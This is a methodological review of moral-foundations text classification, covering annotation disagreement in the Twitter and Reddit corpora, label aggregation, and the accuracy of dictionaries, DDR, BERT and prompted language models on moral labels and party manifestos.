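### What the Reddit corpus changed

In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues set out to cover longer posts and to use the revised version of Moral Foundations Theory. They published the final version in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. The comments come from 12 subreddits (Reddit communities), counting r/Conservative twice because it supplied comments on both American and French politics. The rest of the corpus covers everyday life and includes r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their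 behaviour.

The team again used DDR to find moral comments. Half of the sample had loadings above the 95th percentile and half below it. This method favoured moral content less strongly than the one used for the Twitter corpus, and annotators labelled 63% of the comments nonmoral by majority vote. The corpus still can't be used to estimate how common moral language is on Reddit. In two of its three parts, the team also kept only comments with a score of at least 10 from other users.

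The labels changed in several ways:

- Equality and proportionality replaced fairness. Equality is about equal treatment and outcomes, while proportionality is about people getting what they deserve.
- Annotators no longer gave the virtue and vice of a foundation separate labels.
- A new label, thin morality, covered judgments that don't clearly refer to any foundation, such as "John is a good man". In the Twitter corpus, such a remark had to go under a foundation or count as nonmoral.
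- Annotators rated their confidence as high, middling or low. They could guess at an author's meaning and record that it was a guess.

Thin morality was the most common moral label, with 2,414 comments against 2,032 for care, so a large share of moral talk did not fit the older scheme. The new guide also changed some old labels. One of its examples, a tweet from the earlier corpus that reports a crowd in Baltimore chanting "No justice, no peace", went from nonmoral to proportionality.

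Annotators did not read the posts that the comments replied to, mainly because the posts were long. On r/AmItheAsshole, they had to interpret a verdict without knowing what the person had done.

The most questionable change was in who did the labelling. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose five to do most of the work, partly for their commitment and partly for how well they agreed with others. Yet they repeat Hoover's warning that too much emphasis on agreement suppresses real variation. Choosing annotators who agree has much the same effect as training them to agree, because a student who consistently saw purity where others saw nothing would have been less likely to be chosen.

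There are practical reasons to use a small team of annotators, since some low agreement comes from carelessness and each member can label thousands of comments. But agreement in this corpus is weaker evidence of how a wider group of readers would see the comments. Even within this team, Trager and colleagues report that most kappas were low, with medium to high agreement only on PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. The five annotators also leaned liberal, and their families were richer than the American average.

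### Subjective judgments or unclear instructions

Both teams attribute the disagreement mainly to the subjectivity of morality. Reinig and colleagues, who reviewed 116 papers on morality in text, think vague instructions are also to blame. They describe a Reddit comment of two short sentences that calls both Bernie Sanders and Marine Le Pen's supporters racist. One annotator chose equality, another chose care, purity and equality, and a third chose loyalty and authority, so together they used five of the six foundations. Reinig and colleagues suspect the annotators were matching words to labels, such as "racist" to equality and "supporters" to loyalty, instead of working out what the writer valued.

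Another comment describes the Dutch politician Geert Wilders as "worryingly on the fascist side of things". Two annotators chose equality, apparently for the writer's values, while a third chose only authority, probably for Wilders's. Under the Reddit guide, annotators should label the writer's attitude, so the third seems to have departed from it, but the labels don't record whose values they describe. Reinig and colleagues recommend marking who holds a moral view and what it is about. This would also help with abortion, where both sides in the United States talk about care, but one side means care for the fetus and the other means care for the woman.

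They also argue that the hard part is deciding whether a text is moral at all, because the studies with high agreement had all started with morally charged texts. In one study of news articles, annotators did no better than chance at deciding whether a sentence was moral, but when they agreed that it was, they also agreed very well on the foundation. The All Lives Matter tweets fit this account, with a kappa of 0.02 for the nonmoral label, but the Baltimore tweets don't, because the kappa for that label was 0.57 and no single virtue or vice exceeded 0.33. Rare labels tend to have lower kappas, which partly explains the low figures for virtues and vices, but choosing the foundation was clearly not easy either.

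### Alternatives to the majority vote

If disagreement is partly error, one solution is to remove the worst labels. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues tried this in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022), using the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and a collection of news articles. One method discarded texts whose labels had high entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every annotator gives the same single label. The other discarded individual labels that didn't match those of similar texts. Removing mismatched labels improved classification on all three collections. Removing high-entropy texts helped on Twitter, but only slightly on Reddit and not at all on news.

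These gains are weaker evidence than they seem. The team filtered the data before setting aside a test set, so the test became easier too. They compared the results with those from removing the same amount of data at random, which controls for the amount of data but not its difficulty. Entropy also mixes disagreement with complexity. If every annotator labels a tweet as both harm and cheating, they agree completely, but the entropy is above zero.

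Other researchers want to keep the disagreement among annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, argues that majority voting treats minority views as noise and so silences them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) objects that, because different groups of annotators label different texts, a majority vote can label the same phrase hateful in one post and harmless in another, and a classifier has to learn from both labels.

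Their alternative is a model with a shared language component and a separate output for each annotator. It predicts each person's label and then takes the vote. On 27,665 posts labelled for hate speech, this raised F1 from 57.3 to 59.5, and the spread of the predictions better indicated where people disagreed. Results on emotions were mixed, partly because some annotators had labelled too few texts to learn from. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem by learning a vector for each annotator and adding it to the text's vector, so that all annotators share one output. This predicted individual labels better than separate outputs did for offensiveness and toxicity, with a smaller gain for irony. Neither team tested moral labels.

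Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) used the Reddit corpus in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*. They gave six language models 45 labelled examples and asked them to label new comments. The examples stayed the same, but the labels came either from one of five annotators or from the majority vote. For every model, the majority vote was among the three hardest of the six label sets to predict, and for three models it was the hardest. Across the Reddit corpus and GoEmotions, models also tended to do better with annotators who differed more from the majority.

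Chochlakis and colleagues take this as evidence that voting makes labels inconsistent, but accept that it doesn't explain all of the models' poor performance. Some of it may have a simpler explanation: F1 tends to be higher for more common labels, so an annotator who labels freely can get a higher score. One of the five annotators used the authority label more freely than the others, often when a comment merely mentioned an authority figure.

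The 2026 version of the Reddit paper gives some support to this explanation. Trager and colleagues found that the majority vote was often harder to predict than individual annotators' labels when they used F1, but not with the Jaccard score, which measures how much two sets of labels overlap and is less sensitive to rare labels.

They also tested whether examples from one annotator help a model more than definitions from the coding guide. For the first annotator on their list, the best Jaccard score was 0.70 with examples and 0.60 with definitions, but the best F1, averaged over the foundations, was 0.25 with examples and 0.32 with definitions. They report "modest gains" from personalization in the main text but correctly call the study inconclusive in the appendix.

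These tests gave the models at most 45 examples from each annotator. By majority vote, purity appears in only 2% of the Reddit comments, so a random set of 30 would contain no example of it more than half the time. Davani's method learns from all of an annotator's labels. It would suit five annotators who each labelled thousands of comments, but none of these studies tried it on moral labels.

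## How accurate the classifiers are and whether the measures agree, 2020 to 2026

Annotators disagree about moral language, which limits how well any program can match their labels, but some programs come much closer than others. Hoover and colleagues published the first scores for the Twitter corpus along with the data. They described each tweet by its counts of MFD words, its counts of MFD2 words or its DDR loadings, and trained a simple classifier on each set of numbers to predict the annotators' majority vote. They also trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and learns for itself which patterns matter. These are the F1 scores on tweets the programs had not trained on, with all seven topics pooled:

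| | MFD | MFD2 | DDR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or nonmoral | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Care | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Purity | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

DDR was better than both dictionaries at separating moral tweets from nonmoral ones, and only slightly better than the MFD2 on fairness. It was worse than both dictionaries on the other four foundations. Its average score over the five foundations was 0.41, compared with 0.42 for the MFD and 0.46 for the MFD2, so it did not repeat the large advantage it had in the 2018 hurricane test.

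The scores in the top row are also less impressive than they look. About 53% of the tweets are moral if every tweet without a nonmoral majority counts as moral. A program that called every tweet moral would then have a precision of 0.53, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Both dictionaries scored lower, and DDR scored only slightly higher. On the Hurricane Sandy tweets, calling every tweet moral would score 0.89, more than the LSTM's 0.86. Purity is much rarer, so labeling every tweet as purity would score about 0.16 at most, and even DDR's 0.24 is better.

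The published precision and recall figures need more caution, because the two have probably been swapped in some columns. Hoover and colleagues write that DDR generally had higher recall than the other methods, but in their pooled results it has the lowest recall on every row. In the hate speech set, where about 4% of tweets concern care or harm, they report a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.03 for MFD counting on care. A program that flagged nearly every tweet would produce the reverse. F1 treats precision and recall alike, so a swap would not affect the table above.

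### Reddit, and the loss between corpora

Trager and colleagues tested newer methods on the Reddit corpus. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, by training it further on labelled comments. They compared it with two larger models from 2024, Llama 3 and Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They prompted these models to label comments, with five examples or none, and also fine-tuned Llama. The table gives the best F1 for each approach.

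| | Prompted 8B models | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Equality | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Thin morality | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

BERT scored highest on every label, but its scores varied widely by subject. Its score for care was 0.72 on comments about everyday life and 0.43 on French politics. Authority ranged from 0.51 on American politics to 0.20 on French politics.

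Trager and colleagues conclude that large language models still lag behind fine-tuned models like BERT. That conclusion is too broad because it rests on two small models that were already dated when the paper came out in 2026. The comparison also favoured BERT, since the team trained all of BERT's parameters but only a small set of parameters added to Llama.

They also tested whether a BERT model trained on one corpus works on the other:

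| | Trained and tested on Twitter | Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter | Trained and tested on Reddit | Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | no single label | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

These results, which Trager and colleagues call encouraging, are too weak for most research purposes. The care model trained on Twitter found only 35% of the care comments on Reddit, and about half of its flags were wrong. The Twitter training set had been cut to match the Reddit corpus label by label, so a larger supply of tweets doesn't explain the gap.

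Some of the loss comes from differences in the labels. The Reddit annotators had separate labels for equality, proportionality and thin morality, and the Twitter annotators did not. A model that applies one set of labels correctly will still make mistakes when tested against the other. This probably explains part of the steep fall in the score for fairness, but the definition of care hardly changed, and its score still fell by about 0.2 in both directions.

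Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, tried to reduce this loss by training one system, Mformer, on news, Reddit comments and tweets. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random text with the foundation above a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Mformer's AUC was 4–12% higher than earlier tools' on the kinds of text it had trained on, and up to 17% higher on four other datasets.

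Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, retested Mformer and found an F1 of 0.77 on Twitter, 0.66 on Reddit and 0.53 on news. On four unfamiliar English collections, which included debate arguments and rules of thumb about good behaviour, its F1 was only 0.43 to 0.52, but its AUC was 0.70 to 0.86. Mformer can therefore rank new texts fairly well and still misplace the cutoff between moral and nonmoral, which is a bigger problem for researchers who need to count moral texts than for those who only need to rank them.

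Fu and Rizoiu's system, CHARM, is a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 30% of Mformer's training data, plus a smaller set of tweets in which annotators had marked the words they based their judgments on. CHARM scored higher than Mformer on Reddit, with an F1 of 0.72 in one table and 0.69 in another, and slightly higher on news, but lower on Twitter (0.72 against 0.77). Mformer is built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so Llama's weaker result in the Reddit paper doesn't show that similar models are unsuited to the task.

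### Do large language models miss moral content?

Two 2025 papers by Skórski and Landowska appear to contradict each other. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* compared prompted models from Anthropic and OpenAI with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that the researchers fine-tuned on the corpora, and found that the prompted models missed much of the moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment*, published a few months later, reported that language models miss far less than human annotators do. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter corpus, and the table shows its errors on authority.

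| | Authority tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 in *The Moral Gap* | 58% | 14% |
| Sonnet 4 in *Beyond Human Judgment* | 15% | 25% |
| Average human in *Beyond Human Judgment* | 53% | 13% |

The main difference is what counts as the right answer. *The Moral Gap* counts a tweet as being about authority if any one of its annotators said so. The published error rates imply that this rule labels about 32% of the tweets as authority, whereas the majority vote labels at most 9%. Sonnet 4 flagged about 23%, more than twice as many as the majority vote, but under the any-annotator rule it is scored as missing over half of the authority tweets.

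*Beyond Human Judgment* treats the right answer as unknown and estimates it from all the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. For each possible answer *k*, the model calculates

P(*k*) ∝ (how common *k* is) × (the probability of each annotator's label if *k* is true, multiplied together)

Suppose that 10% of tweets are about authority, and that each annotator flags half of those and 5% of the rest. If only one of three annotators flags a tweet, there is a 24% probability that it is about authority. The any-annotator rule would count this tweet as a definite case, so a language model that left it unflagged would be scored as wrong, even though it would probably be right under the Bayesian estimate.

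*The Moral Gap* and *Beyond Human Judgment* do not contradict each other. Sonnet 4 misses many labels that only one person gave, but it finds more of the estimated consensus labels than a typical annotator does. The papers also use different comparisons: *The Moral Gap* compares language models with a fine-tuned model, while *Beyond Human Judgment* compares them with individual people.

The Bayesian result probably overstates the language models' accuracy, because Skorski and Landowska added each model to the pool of annotators before estimating the right answers. In the example above, suppose a language model flags 85% of authority tweets and 25% of the rest. If it flags the doubtful tweet, the estimated probability that the tweet is about authority rises from 24% to 51%, so the model's own label has made the estimate favour its answer. Human labels also influence the estimate, but each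 person labelled only part of the corpus, while the language model labelled all of it. Estimating the answers from the human labels alone would be a fairer test.

Whether language models beat people also depends on the task. Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on moral and on nonmoral texts) of 74% when judging whether a Reddit comment has any moral content, compared with 75% for the average annotator. DeepSeek-V3 scored 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%.

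Skorski and Landowska asked an expert to review posts in which the models had labeled much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the models in most cases, but some of the published examples are doubtful. Sonnet 4 labels a comment telling someone to call the police about a stolen cat as an appeal to authority, though the comment is at least as likely to be practical advice.

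*The Moral Gap* gives good evidence that fine-tuning helps when labelled data from the same source exist. For care on Reddit, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.71 and Sonnet 4 had 0.61. But DeBERTa fell to 0.62 when tested outside its training corpus, so most of its advantage disappeared. For fairness in tweets, Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for DeBERTa, again tested outside its training corpus.

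The prompt also affects accuracy. When Skórski and Landowska gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a more detailed prompt that pushed it to find more cases, the share of authority tweets it missed fell from 55% to 34%, and its F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59. However, it also wrongly flagged twice as many tweets.

These language models all date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 are much more capable in general, so prompting them may produce better scores than those above. But using a better model doesn't determine which annotators were right, and the choice of rule for deciding that changed Sonnet 4's apparent error rate by more than 40 percentage points.

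### Six tools on the same manifestos

Most researchers who use these tools have no labelled data and simply apply one to their texts. Stecker and Hopp tested whether the choice of tool matters. They took 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, German, Dutch or Spanish. They scored English versions of all 961,455 sentences with six tools: the MFD, the MFD2, DDR, CCR, the eMFD (a dictionary whose word weights come from passages that crowdworkers highlighted in news articles) and MoralBERT (a set of fine-tuned BERT models). They averaged the sentence scores for each manifesto.

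They compared the scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of manifesto pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relationship, and 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order.

Average correlations between the tools were so low that Stecker and Hopp see no real connection between most of them. The clearest exception was the MFD and MFD2, which share many words. CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD, but DDR was mostly unrelated to the other tools.

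DDR's scores for different foundations were strongly correlated, mostly at 0.6 to 0.9, so a manifesto that scored high on care tended to score high on purity and authority too. With the MFD and MFD2, the foundations were almost unrelated. DDR seems to measure something general, perhaps moral or emotional tone, and to have trouble telling one foundation from another. This would fit its results on the Twitter corpus, where it was better than word counting at finding moral tweets but worse at finding most foundations. Wang and Inbar found that Democrats in Congress scored higher than Republicans in all ten DDR categories. If the categories are also correlated in tweets, those ten differences are closer to a single result than to ten independent ones.

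Stecker and Hopp also compared scores for the English translations with scores for the originals, using translated versions of the tools. CCR's correlations were mostly around 0.6 and DDR's mostly above 0.6, while the MFD's ranged from 0 to just over 0.5. Their discussion describes DDR as the least consistent across languages, but these results show that the MFD was.

### How the choice of tool changes a finding

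Low correlations might not matter if every tool led to the same conclusions. To check, Stecker and Hopp repeated a 2022 study by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold, who had used the MFD to test whether a party's ideology predicts the moral language in its manifesto. Experts rated party ideology on a scale from green and libertarian to traditionalist and nationalist, and their scores were available for 92 manifestos. The models adjusted for the year, whether the party was in government and, where necessary, differences between countries.

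The answer depended on the tool:

- DDR and the eMFD showed almost no relationship between ideology and moral language.
- The MFD showed a relationship for three of the five virtues.
- For fairness, the dictionaries and CCR gave opposite answers. Traditionalist parties used less fairness language according to the dictionaries and more according to CCR.
- In the original languages, the MFD linked traditionalism with more care language in Dutch- and German-speaking countries, but with less in English-speaking ones.

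A researcher could therefore find evidence for or against Moral Foundations Theory, depending on the tool. But 92 manifestos is a small sample, and six tools with ten scores each make 60 possible tests, of which about three would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The replication also differed from the original, which analysed sentences and adjusted for their emotional tone. The low correlations across all 810 manifestos are stronger evidence of a problem than any single reversal.

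Fu and Rizoiu used CHARM to score tweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020, and found that people tended to retweet others with similar moral profiles. The correlation was highest for loyalty, at 0.46, and lowest for purity, at 0.27. In Dehghani's 2016 study of the government shutdown, purity was the foundation most clearly related to who followed whom. The two studies differ in topic, kind of social tie, and measure, so the newer one doesn't refute the older, but it gives little support to the idea that purity is especially important for social ties in general.

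### Dictionaries against human readers

Human labels are needed to tell which tool is right when tools disagree, because the correlations can't show this. In *Moral reckoning*, Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for German manifestos. Two trained coders marked every passage on immigration, culture or the media that presented something as moral or immoral, and found about 1,100 passages each. Four coders then assigned foundations to these passages, and the team kept the labels that at least three coders chose. The team used these labels to calculate scores for each party and topic, and compared them with scores from the MFD, MFD2, eMFD and a multilingual dictionary made for political texts.

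The two human coders' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. The coders found no cases of purity, so the team could test the dictionaries on only four foundations. No dictionary correlated significantly with the coders on all four. The English version of the political dictionary came closest, with three, but the German version had only weak correlations, on two foundations, even though the manifestos were in German.

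The agreement between the coders mostly shows that they marked similar passages, because both sets of scores appear to use foundation labels from the same team of four. There were also few parties and topics, so a dictionary's correlation with the coders could be moderate and still not be statistically significant.

A more convincing reason for the dictionaries' failure is that only about a fifth of the passages named an abstract value such as freedom. The rest described actions and goals, often in ordinary words that no moral dictionary would list. Dictionaries also can't identify whose values a sentence expresses. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative politician who mentions that the Greens were calling for "fair digital markets", which a dictionary would count as fairness language from the conservative.

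### Validation on each new kind of text

DDR's developers designed it for short texts such as tweets. Stecker and Hopp tested it on manifestos, but they scored single sentences, many of them no longer than a tweet, and averaged the scores only afterwards. On actual tweets, DDR did worse than both dictionaries on four of the five foundations.

A better objection is that Stecker and Hopp may not have tested DDR at its best. They used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and Garten and colleagues had already found that such embeddings did worse than ones trained on news. Rehbein and colleagues did not test DDR, so their results are evidence only against dictionaries.

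The most common defence of these tools is that any of them can be useful if researchers validate it on the kind of text they want to study. This is right, and such validation sometimes succeeds, as when Kennedy's team validated DDR for Nazi propaganda. Hoover and colleagues advise labelling some texts from any new source and adding them to the Twitter corpus as training data. Stecker and Hopp consider CCR the most promising tool for multilingual work, partly because it came closest to professional coders' labels for traditional morality, but they still want researchers to validate it for each use.

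Validating a tool on rare foundations requires many labeled comments. A random sample of 500 comments from the Reddit corpus would contain only about ten cases of purity. If a tool found five of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

A tool with a good overall score can also give misleading comparisons between groups. Suppose that two parties use fairness language equally often, but a tool detects 60% of the first party's fairness language and only 40% of the second's, because the second party prefers words like "deserve" to words like "equality". The first party will seem to talk about fairness 50% more often than the second. Researchers would notice this only if they checked the tool's errors separately for each party, which takes about twice as many labelled texts.
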